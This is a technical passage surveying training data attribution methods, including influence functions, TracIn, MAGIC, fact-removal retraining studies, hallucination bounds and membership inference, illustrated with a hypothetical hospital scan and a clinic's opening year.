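Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement between the estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

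1. Retraining starts from random weights, while the estimate describes a change near the trained ones.
2. Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the trained ones.
3. Training stopped early, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
4. The estimate replaces a curve with a straight line.
5. The iterative method solves for the inverse Hessian only approximately.

The first three accounted for most of the disagreement on every task tested. In the example with one weight, the first alone reverses the answer. If we delete scan 417 and continue training from $w = 5$, the remaining examples don't change $w$, so the model keeps the diagnosis that a model trained from scratch would not make.

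Bae and colleagues showed that the estimates closely match a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. It describes the weights that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\bigl(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\bigr) \;-\; \epsilon L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2,$$

where $\theta^s$ are the trained weights, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for training input $x_i$, and $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far that output has moved. The middle term rewards a worse fit to example $z$. The other two penalize changes to the model's outputs on the training data and to its weights. The solution is a model that has partly unlearned one example and is otherwise as similar as possible to the original.

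This formulation also justifies the common practice of replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs and has no negative curvature for standard losses. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the damped Gauss–Newton formula gives the exact influence for the proximal Bregman response function, rather than an approximation to the original response function. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same formula for language models. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that the original formulation performs poorly in practice.

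Bae and colleagues argue that the alternative quantity serves many of the same purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. They also consider it better in one respect, because it leaves out the effect of training for longer. But it can't replace leave-one-out retraining for a hospital that wants to know whether a new model trained without scan 417 would miss the disease. The quantity keeps the model's outputs and weights close to their present values, so it excludes much of what retraining could change.

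#### Influence that fades during retraining

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, argue that the main problem is that retraining may not reach the solution the formula approximates. They prove that such a solution for the slightly altered data usually exists near the trained weights, so the lack of a unique minimum matters less than people had assumed. In their experiments, two runs that differed only in the emphasis on a few examples moved apart exponentially, even with the same batches in the same order.

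Schioppa and colleagues tested influence estimates on a partly trained model. They slightly reduced the weight of a single training example, continued training, and compared the changes in loss on 16 test cases with the estimates. They repeated this for 32 training examples. For BERT, which they trained to classify film reviews, the correlation was high after a few steps and then fell quickly to around zero. For an image classifier, it was never as high, and it also declined. They conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a short period of further training but not of retraining from scratch.

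Some of the poor results in this literature are also due to noise in the retraining. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) removed roughly 1,000 images one at a time, retraining a small network after each removal. They repeated this with different starting weights and correlated the two sets of leave-one-out scores. The average correlation was 0.043 on one dataset of handwritten characters and 0.008 on another. No estimate could closely match both sets of scores when the two sets barely agree. Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend averaging scores over several models, much as the definition of influence averages over training randomness.

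### Tracing an example through the training steps

Later methods use the training run as well as the finished model. TracIn, from 2020, starts from the fact that a training step on example $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. To first order, this lowers the loss on a test case by $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. Using copies of the model saved at $k$ points during training, TracIn adds up these contributions:

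$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \eta_j\, \nabla L(z,\theta_j)^{\top}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_j).$$

This method requires no Hessian, and it captures a rare example's effect early in training, when the model has not yet fitted the example and its gradient is still large. In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiments, the scores were also fairly stable, with correlations of about 0.8 between different starting weights. But stable scores can still be inaccurate, and Schioppa and colleagues point out that the sum leaves out the effect of each step on all the later ones. If an example is missing from step 10, the model starts step 11 with different weights and so computes a different gradient.

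TRAK, from 2023, mainly aims to reduce computation. Each example's gradient has one entry per weight, so storing the gradients for a whole dataset is impractical. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, approximately preserving the dot products between gradients. It then estimates influence from these short lists and averages over several trained models. It is much faster than retraining when there are many predictions to explain, but it still relies on a simplified picture of how the network responds to its data.

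Unrolling restores the interaction between steps that TracIn leaves out. Suppose example $z$ is missing from step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the standard first-order estimate for the change in test loss:

$$\eta_s\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_T)^{\top} \Bigl[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_t H_t)\Bigr] \nabla L(z,\theta_s).$$

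The gradient on the right is the initial shift in the weights. Each factor in brackets gives the effect of one later step on that shift, where $H_t$ is the Hessian for that step's batch and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the learning rate times the curvature is 0.1, each step multiplies the shift by 0.9, and only 12 percent remains after 20 steps. If the curvature is negative and equally large, each step multiplies the shift by 1.1, and it grows almost sevenfold over 20 steps. TracIn in effect sets all the factors to 1. SOURCE, a method from 2024, approximates their product without following every step exactly.

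### Differentiating the whole training run

MAGIC, the 2025 method that separates the average model from one particular model, computes the derivative exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom treat the entire training run as one long function, with the weight of each training example as an input and the loss on one test case as the output. Once the seed and the order of the batches are fixed, the calculation runs backward:

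1. Compute how the test loss depends on the final weights of the model.
2. Load the saved state of the model from just before the last training step. Calculate how the weight of each example in that batch affected the test loss through that step.
3. Calculate how the test loss depends on the earlier state, and repeat for the step before.
4. At the start of training, add up each example's contributions over all the steps.

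For each training example, the result is the rate at which the test loss would change if that example counted slightly more or less in this training run. The calculation doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, and it doesn't use an inverse Hessian, so it requires no damping.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested it with the linear datamodeling score, the usual measure of accuracy for these methods. They retrained the model many times, leaving out a random subset of the training data each time, and recorded the loss on a test case. They then predicted each loss by adding up the estimated effects of the removed examples. The score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual losses, averaged over test cases.

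With a random 1 percent of CIFAR-10 removed, MAGIC scored 0.96, against 0.25 for the best earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, trained further on instructions and answers, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the earlier estimates had the wrong order of magnitude. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because the earlier methods are designed to predict the average over training runs and the test used one fixed run. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the removed share rose to 20 percent, because a straight-line estimate gets worse further from the full dataset.

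The method requires one of the smoother training procedures mentioned earlier, in which doubling the reduction in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the output. With other procedures, one workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the estimates then leave out whatever the model learned from an example during those steps.

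MAGIC also needs a separate backward calculation for each test case, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, this takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Ilyas and Engstrom report that the earlier methods take 20 to 100 times longer for a single prediction. But MAGIC's total computation grows in proportion to the number of predictions, while that of the earlier methods stays about the same.

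#### Fewer backward runs

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by mixing predictions. Differentiation is linear, so a backward run that starts from a weighted sum of 500 test losses returns the same weighted sum of their 500 lists of influences. After 50 such runs with different mixtures, the method estimates each prediction's list as the closest combination of the 50 measured lists. The paper gives two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE is designed to reproduce the whole table of influences, which gives more importance to predictions with large influences, while SPELL gives every prediction equal importance.

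| Method and number of backward runs for 500 predictions | Score on CIFAR-10 | Score on short stories |
|---|---|---|
| SPELL, 50 runs | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL, 100 runs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC, 500 runs | 0.91 | 0.995 |

These scores are for removing a random 1 percent of the data. SPELL did better than other methods that need little computation, such as random mixtures, but with a tenth of the computation it scored well under half as high as MAGIC. MAGE's results show how much the measure of success matters. With 100 runs on CIFAR-10, its relative error over the whole table was only 0.16, yet its linear datamodeling score was 0.34, because it had mostly captured the few predictions with the largest influences. A clinic that wants to understand one patient's diagnosis would do better to use a full backward run for that patient.

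### What random removals reveal about one rare example

Removing 1 percent of CIFAR-10 means removing 500 images, most of them ordinary, so the score depends on how well a method predicts the sum of many small effects. Suppose 50,000 examples have effects of typical size 1 on a prediction, and one rare example has an effect of 10. A method that gets every other example right but gives the rare one a score of 0 would still reach a correlation of about 0.999. Even if the rare example's effect were 100, the correlation would be about 0.91. Chen and colleagues retrained 300 models for each removal fraction, so with 1 percent removed, each example is missing from only about three of them.

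A method can therefore score as high as MAGIC and still make a large error on the one example that decides a diagnosis. The leverage example gives a reason to expect such errors. If we applied MAGIC to the ten patients with lesions and trained the line until it stopped changing, it would compute the derivative exactly and estimate a change of −0.9 weeks for the isolated patient, when the true change is −9 weeks. Using an exact derivative removes the errors due to damping and early stopping, but the result is still a straight-line estimate.

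Direct tests on single examples give much more varied results. Deng and colleagues removed one example from one training step, replayed the rest of the run unchanged, and compared the change in loss with the change each of two unrolling formulas predicted. The first formula assumes plain gradient steps, while the second accounts for AdamW, the optimizer used to train the models, which rescales each step using running averages of past gradients.

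| Model and data | Learning rate | Correlation, plain formula | Correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
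| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Large steps made the estimates worse, and so did a long stretch of training after the removal. Near the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate Deng and colleagues tried on handwritten digits. So an example that a model learns early is harder to assess than one from the last few batches. They also derive a warning signal that requires no retraining. In networks trained on the digits, it correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error in the estimated weights, so it could help identify the examples whose estimates are least reliable.

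Their test is still narrower than deleting a record, which would remove it from every pass through the data. It also measures how well a formula ranks training examples in general, not rare ones in particular. Feldman and Zhang's 1,298 ImageNet test images, each with one known influential training image, would make a more relevant test. An estimate would pass if it ranked that training image first and correctly predicted how often networks trained without it misclassify the test image.

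One of Koh and Liang's experiments shows that influence estimates can find a single training example that decides a prediction, at least in a favourable setting. They trained only the last layer of an image classifier on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. For each of 591 test images that the model classified correctly, they used influence estimates to choose changes to one training photograph that were too small to see, then retrained the layer. This reversed the prediction for 335 of the test images, or 57 percent. The setting was favourable because a model with only one trainable layer behaves like a linear classifier, for which the estimates are most accurate.

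For a full network, the safest use of these methods is to produce a shortlist. If a hospital suspects that a diagnosis depends on one scan, an influence estimate can reduce 50,000 candidates to perhaps ten. The hospital can then train 100 models on the full data and 100 more with each of the ten scans left out in turn. This takes 1,100 runs, whereas testing every scan this way would take about five million. The shortlist may omit a decisive scan, particularly one that the network has fitted so well that its gradient is close to zero. So even if leaving out any one of the ten doesn't change the diagnosis, it may still depend on a single scan outside the shortlist.

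## Facts a language model has seen only a few times

A language model's answer can depend on one training document or on several that contain the same fact. Suppose a local newspaper once reported that a village clinic opened in 1931, and a model correctly answers "1931" when asked for the year. If no other document gives the year, a model retrained without the article would probably no longer answer correctly. But if a parish newsletter and a doctor's memoir also give the year, in different words, deleting any one of the three documents would change nothing, as with the clinic's two rare scans.

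Or perhaps no document gives the year, and the model made a lucky guess after learning that most clinics in the district opened around 1930. The answer is the same in every case, so we can't tell from it which documents it depends on.

### Counterfactual memorization

Counterfactual memorization is the memorization score applied to text. A model can predict a text partly right, so the definition replaces the probability of a correct label with a measure $M(h, x)$ of how well model $h$ predicts text $x$. One such measure is the share of words that the model predicts correctly from the words before them. For training text $x_i$,

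$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \mathbb{E}_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[M(h, x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[M(h, x_i)].$$

If models trained with the newspaper article predict 70 percent of its words on average, and models trained without it predict 55 percent, the article's score is 0.15.

The score describes the whole article, and the opening year is only one word of it. To find out whether the answer "1931" depends on the article, we need to measure the article's influence on that answer when the model is given the question. This measurement still covers only one of the documents that give the year, so researchers who want to know whether a model learned a fact from text that states it try to remove every such document before retraining.

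### Facts seen once and facts never seen

The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data also helps predict how often a model will be wrong about facts it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala proved a first version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Both versions concern base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet trained further to act as assistants.

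The result covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* was published in 1977. By contrast, a model that has learned arithmetic can do sums it has never seen.

Training data might contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, 20 million of which are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. If we remove one of the 100 million statements at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the remaining data doesn't contain that person's birthday. A new question from the same source is much like the removed statement, so about 20 percent of new questions will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the data. For those questions, the model can only guess among 365 dates. Statisticians call this 20 percent figure the Good–Turing estimate.

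The predicted errors are therefore mainly about people who are not in the data at all. A model could memorize every birthday that appears once and still make these errors, because those birthdays only indicate how many others are missing.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

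Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the model's error rate, and $\mathrm{sr}$ is the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once divided by the number of training examples $N$. $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If $\delta$ is zero, the bound for the 100 million statements is

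$$0.200 - 0.005 - 0.015 = 0.180.$$

Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of at most about 0.201 in this setting, so the singleton rate predicts the error rate closely. The lower bound on the error rate is much weaker for small datasets, falling to about 0.077 for one million statements with the same singleton rate.

#### The premises

The theorem assumes that the training data contains no false statements, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that each correct answer is random and independent of the others. It also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training data mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the data contains falsehoods or users ask different questions. But different questions need not lead to more errors, because users who mostly ask about famous people will rarely ask for a birthday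 missing from the data. When answers are not independent, a model can also do far better than the theorem allows. For example, it can guess a clinic's unseen opening year if clinics in the same district opened at about the same time.

The 2023 version also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the average unseen statement. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption, the bound becomes vacuous once the training data is large enough.

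Kalai and Vempala also point out that the argument does not explain why models invent references to articles. References to published articles usually appear several times in the training data, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. They suggest other causes, such as a model's limited capacity.

#### Why "I don't know" avoids the bound

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. The theorem requires less than this. For birthdays, it uses only the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. The quantity $\delta$ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the source of the training text.

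Suppose a model never makes an error because it knows every birthday in its training data and replies "I don't know" about everybody else. The responses it gives have a total probability of 1 under the model but only 0.8 in text that always gives a date, so $\delta$ is 0.2. Subtracting $\delta$ from the singleton rate of 0.2 gives zero, so the bound no longer requires any errors.

The theorem therefore shows that a language model will make things up if it closely imitates text that seldom admits ignorance, but not that every language model must. Kalai and colleagues argue that base models do imitate their training text closely, because when $\delta$ is large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce the training loss.

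Later training can make a model abstain more often. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reduces errors by deliberately making models miscalibrated, so that they give more probability to facts they have learned well. But developers have a reason to reward guessing, because nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise a model's score but not lower it. They propose penalizing wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 90 percent confident.

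### How accuracy rises with the number of documents

The theorem allows a model to recall every fact it has seen once, but real models recall such facts poorly. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so BLOOM's lower accuracy on them was not simply because they were harder.

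These counts overstate how many documents support each answer. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the matching documents and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Ten matching documents may therefore include only three or four that state the fact.

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models on Wikipedia and tested them on multiple-choice questions about facts such as a country's capital. For each fact, they counted the sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer. The models were 26 to 33 percent accurate on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and 79 to 89 percent accurate on facts with more. Larger models did better on the rarer facts but had no consistent advantage on the common ones.

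Christoph and colleagues also fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer given $x$ supporting sentences. For their most accurate model, it is

$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{0.12}}.$$

This gives 12 percent with no supporting sentence, 19 percent with one and 34 percent with ten. The first sentence adds about 7 percentage points on average. The curve compares different facts, so it doesn't show what would happen if we deleted a fact's only supporting sentence. The 12 percent reflects both statements that the matching missed and what Christoph and colleagues call educated guesses.

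### Retraining without the supporting documents

Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of documents directly, by training a model with 4.8 billion weights and then training another without any of the documents that matched a sample of questions. The deleted documents made up about 30 percent of the dataset. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many matching documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first model had usually failed to learn the answers from those documents and so had seldom answered correctly.

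In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested which documents they had to replace to stop a model from learning a fact. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They picked facts that a model had learned during a particular stretch of training, replaced related documents in that stretch, and ran it again. Replacing the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer lowered accuracy on those facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always giving the most common answer. They suppressed learning completely only by replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer, which made up 17 to 44 percent of the documents.

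The models may have learned part of each fact earlier in training, or combined information from several documents. Nadkarni and colleagues ran each version five times because repeating the same stretch of training on the same data gave different results.

A fact removed from the training data in one language can also survive in another. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and continued training it on Persian text from which they had removed sentences about 500 selected facts. Removing the sentences that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer left some trace of the facts. When they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject, the model could no longer give most of the facts in Persian, even those it had learned in English.

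Oji and colleagues also show that a model can guess the right answer without knowing the fact. If it has to choose a Persian writer's birthplace from a random list of the world's cities, it can pick the Iranian one because of the writer's name. They therefore used wrong answers of the same kind as the right one, such as other large Iranian cities, and accuracy was much lower.

In November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues published *Under the Influence*, a controlled test that combined retraining with attribution. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To test knowledge of facts, they used one model trained on openly licensed text and one trained on Wikipedia, and considered only facts whose subject and answer appeared together at least ten times. A model counted as knowing a fact if it chose the right answer for all three wordings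 of the question. They then trained new models without the sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and without most of the sentences that mentioned only the rarer of the two.

| Training data | Facts with enough support | Known by the full model | Of these, lost after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed text | 601 | About 113 | 52 |
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | About 660 | 261 |

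In both cases, the new models still got more than half of the known facts right. The filter probably missed some sentences because they used other names, and some of the correct answers may have been guesses that favoured common answers such as "France". The new models also correctly answered some questions that the full models had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing Warsaw, for instance, stopped it from competing with Prague as the answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

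Training randomness could also explain both the gains and the losses. Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model on each version of the data, so they could not separate the effect of randomness from the effect of the missing sentences. Every fact also had at least ten supporting sentences, so the study does not show how many answers depend on just one.

### Whether attribution finds the supporting text

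Sindlinger and colleagues next checked whether influence estimates would find the sentences they had removed. They used only questions that the full model answered correctly and the retrained model did not, which is good evidence that the removed sentences mattered as a group. They also tested four grammatical patterns the same way. For each question, three methods based on influence functions ranked about five million training sentences by how much more each one supported the correct version than an incorrect one, in order to isolate the fact or pattern.

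For comparison, the researchers used BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. It ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

| What the model learned | Example | Relevant sentences in the top ten, best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
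| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | "Paris is in France" | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | "Paris is in France" | 26% | Lower |

The comparison is unfair to keyword search on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the subtraction cancels "Paris" and the search returns any sentence about France. Keyword search did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct version alone, as someone investigating a real answer would have to.

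Sindlinger and colleagues summarize earlier tests in which keyword search also did better than influence methods. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) taught a model new facts from short template sentences, and the keyword search method BM25 was better than the influence method TracIn at finding the sentence behind each answer. Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced TrackStar, an influence method designed for large language models, and found that BM25 still retrieved more of the texts that state a fact. When Ruis and colleagues (2025) used influence estimates on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, a document supporting the answer was among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

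### A document that states an answer may not have caused it

All these tests count an attribution method as successful if it finds text that states the answer, even if that text didn't cause the model to give it. The newspaper article, the newsletter and the memoir all state the year 1931, but each may have an influence of zero. The model might have guessed the year from a list of other clinics' opening dates that never mentions the village.

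A low score therefore doesn't prove that an influence estimate is wrong. In Sindlinger and colleagues' study, 66 percent of the sentences ranked in the top ten for the Wikipedia model mentioned only the subject or only the answer, and 19 percent mentioned both. Sentences about Paris that never mention France may still have helped the model. But the ranking also favoured very short fragments, such as a place name followed by a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a step in their calculation that gives each word more weight in a short text.

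Only retraining can show which texts mattered, and keyword search has done better than one might expect in the few direct tests. For school science questions from a benchmark called SciQ, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents ranked highly by BM25, a keyword search method, and repeated part of the training. Accuracy on questions that the smaller OLMo model had just learned to answer fell from 90 to 48 percent. When they chose documents with a neural search system that matches meaning instead of words, it fell only to 59 percent. Documents that share words with a question therefore had an effect as a group, but the experiment does not show that any single document was decisive.

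In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested single passages by adding training on them instead of removing it. After a small model had written a sentence about a Wikipedia subject, they trained it for one more step on the passage that each attribution method ranked first. The probability of the sentence changed by an average of 159 percent with keyword search, 4 percent with TrackStar and 1.6 percent with a random passage.

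Berdoz and colleagues' own method, DABGO, produced a change of 134 percent. It trains one copy of the model towards the generated sentence and another away from it, then looks for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies. DABGO did better than keyword search when they used more than one passage, and also on literary text, where a passage can influence the style of a sentence without sharing its words. They confirmed the literary result by retraining without the top-ranked passages, but for only four generated sentences.

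Influence estimates have also not reliably predicted how removing training examples changes a model's behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used them to find the examples that most increased or decreased four language models' tendency to decline unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses changed the models' behaviour much more than rewriting those of random examples, so the estimates had identified examples that could change the behaviour.

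#### Different methods find different documents

Attribution methods also disagree with one another. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models, after training each model further on five datasets. The methods fell into four groups, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, shared words, or similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model.

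Schoenegger and Roth took random pairs of training documents and tested how well one method's scores predicted which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were consistently more than 75 percent accurate only for methods from the same group. Between groups, accuracy exceeded 65 percent only when one method relied on shared words and the other on similar meaning.

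This comparison shows that the choice of method can determine which document appears responsible. Schoenegger and Roth warn that somebody acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their claim. They did not retrain any models without the documents, so the comparison does not show which methods are right.

#### What text matching can show

Exact text matching avoids some of this uncertainty because it checks only whether the same text appears in the training data. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match a model's output word for word. This is possible because the institute publishes the data. A match proves that the passage was available to the model during training. If the passage is long and unusual and appears in only one document, by far the most likely explanation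 is that the model copied it from that document.

A short match is much weaker evidence. Thousands of documents may contain "opened in 1931", most of them not about the clinic. The search can also miss the real source. The newspaper may have written that the clinic "first received patients in the spring of 1931", and the model may have paraphrased it, so an answer with no match is not necessarily a guess. Even when the search does find a match, the model might have given the same answer without that document.

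### Learned in training or found while answering

The document behind a chatbot's answer may have played no part in training, because many chatbots search the web and write their answers from the pages they find. A page posted in the morning can determine an answer that afternoon, and taking the page down can change the answer without retraining.

Public examples are difficult to interpret. Chatbots have repeated claims about an invented disease that came from fake preprints, which are papers posted online before other scientists review them. We can't tell from the repetition alone whether the models learned about the disease in training or found the preprints while answering. To find out, we could ask again with web search switched off, or use a model whose training data ended before the preprints appeared. We should also ask about a second made-up disease that no document mentions. If the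 model describes that one just as confidently, it may be assuming that any disease named in a question is real.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" does not refer to a real technique. It seems to have arisen when software that digitized an old paper joined words from two neighbouring columns. If a model without web access repeatedly completes scientific sentences with this phrase, it almost certainly learned the phrase in training, because nobody would arrive at it by reasoning about microscopes. But published papers have since repeated the phrase, so these completions would not show that the model depends on the original scan or on any other single document.

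Researchers can avoid this difficulty by planting documents in the training data. These experiments show that a small, fixed number of documents can affect even large models.

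## Membership inference and what it shows about dependence

Membership inference tries to determine whether a model trained on a particular record. Unlike planting documents in the training data, it can be attempted without the cooperation of whoever trains the model, using only the finished model and the record. The answer alone can be harmful. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that taking part in a medical study can reveal that a person has the disease under study.

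If a training record strongly influences any of a model's predictions, membership inference can in principle detect that the record was in the training set. However, a positive result does not show that a prediction depends on the record, and a detectable record may have no influence on predictions about anyone else.

### Two hypotheses and two error rates

*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) writes the question as a statistical test between two hypotheses:

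$$H_0: \text{the record is not in the training data} \qquad H_1: \text{the record is in the training data}.$$

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe a game for measuring how well a membership inference attack works. A challenger trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training data (a member) or a fresh one from the same source (a non-member). The attacker sees the record, queries the model and guesses whether the record is a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it calls members.

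Many earlier studies reported only the attacker's average accuracy, which can hide a few badly exposed people. Suppose two attackers each guess whether 100,000 people are members, and half of them are. The first attacker knows the right answer for 100 people and guesses at random for the rest. The second has a 50.05 percent chance of being right about each person. Both get about 50,050 guesses right, but only the first knows for certain whether any particular person is a member. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 or 0.001 percent.

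The simplest attack classifies a record as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is low. Against an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, this attack was right about 60 percent of the time. But among the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as the most likely members, only 48 percent were members. The 1 percent with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attack could reliably identify some non-members but no members.

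### From memorization to a membership test

The link to memorization follows from the definitions. Consider an attacker who says "member" whenever the model gives record $i$ its correct label. Over many training runs that include the record, the attacker's true-positive rate is the share of models that label it correctly. The false-positive rate is the same share over runs without the record. Therefore

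$$\mathrm{TPR}_i - \mathrm{FPR}_i = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i] = \mathrm{mem}(i).$$

Suppose 98 of 100 networks trained with scan 417 label it correctly, compared with 5 of 100 trained without it. The difference between the two rates is 0.93. These rates describe one record over many training runs, whereas the rates in the membership inference game describe many records.

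This attacker does poorly on most records. Feldman shows that the average memorization score, taken over possible datasets, equals the expected gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new cases. If a model is 100 percent accurate on its training data and 92 percent accurate on new cases, the attacker's average advantage is only 0.08. The attacker wins the coin-toss game 54 percent of the time and wrongly identifies 92 percent of non-members as members. The same crude rule works for scan 417 because a network that hasn't trained on the scan seldom labels it correctly.

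The same argument applies to predictions about other people. Suppose the attacker queries the model with the new patient's scan $x$ and says "member" whenever the model outputs the rare disease, $y$. The attacker's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate is then $\mathrm{infl}(i;x,y)$. In the earlier example, 80 in 100 networks trained with scan 417 gave the diagnosis, compared with 5 in 100 trained without it. The diagnosis is therefore 16 times as likely from a network that trained on scan 417, so it is evidence that scan 417 was in the training data.

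If training on a record changes the probability of a prediction, an attacker can use that prediction to test whether the record was in the training set, and the test is at least as strong as the record's influence. If the record makes the prediction less likely, the attacker reverses the test's answer. So if no possible test for a record could achieve a difference of more than 0.05 between its true and false positive rates, the record cannot change the probability of any prediction by more than 0.05. Differential privacy sets a limit of this kind for every record.

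### Detection without a changed answer

An attacker may be able to detect a training example that the model hasn't memorized, because training on an example can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. A healthy scan that resembles hundreds of others has a memorization score of 0, since networks label it "healthy" whether or not they trained on it. But they may give "healthy" a probability of about 0.999 if they trained on the scan and about 0.982 if they didn't. An attacker who can see these probabilities can use this difference to try to infer whether a network trained on the scan.

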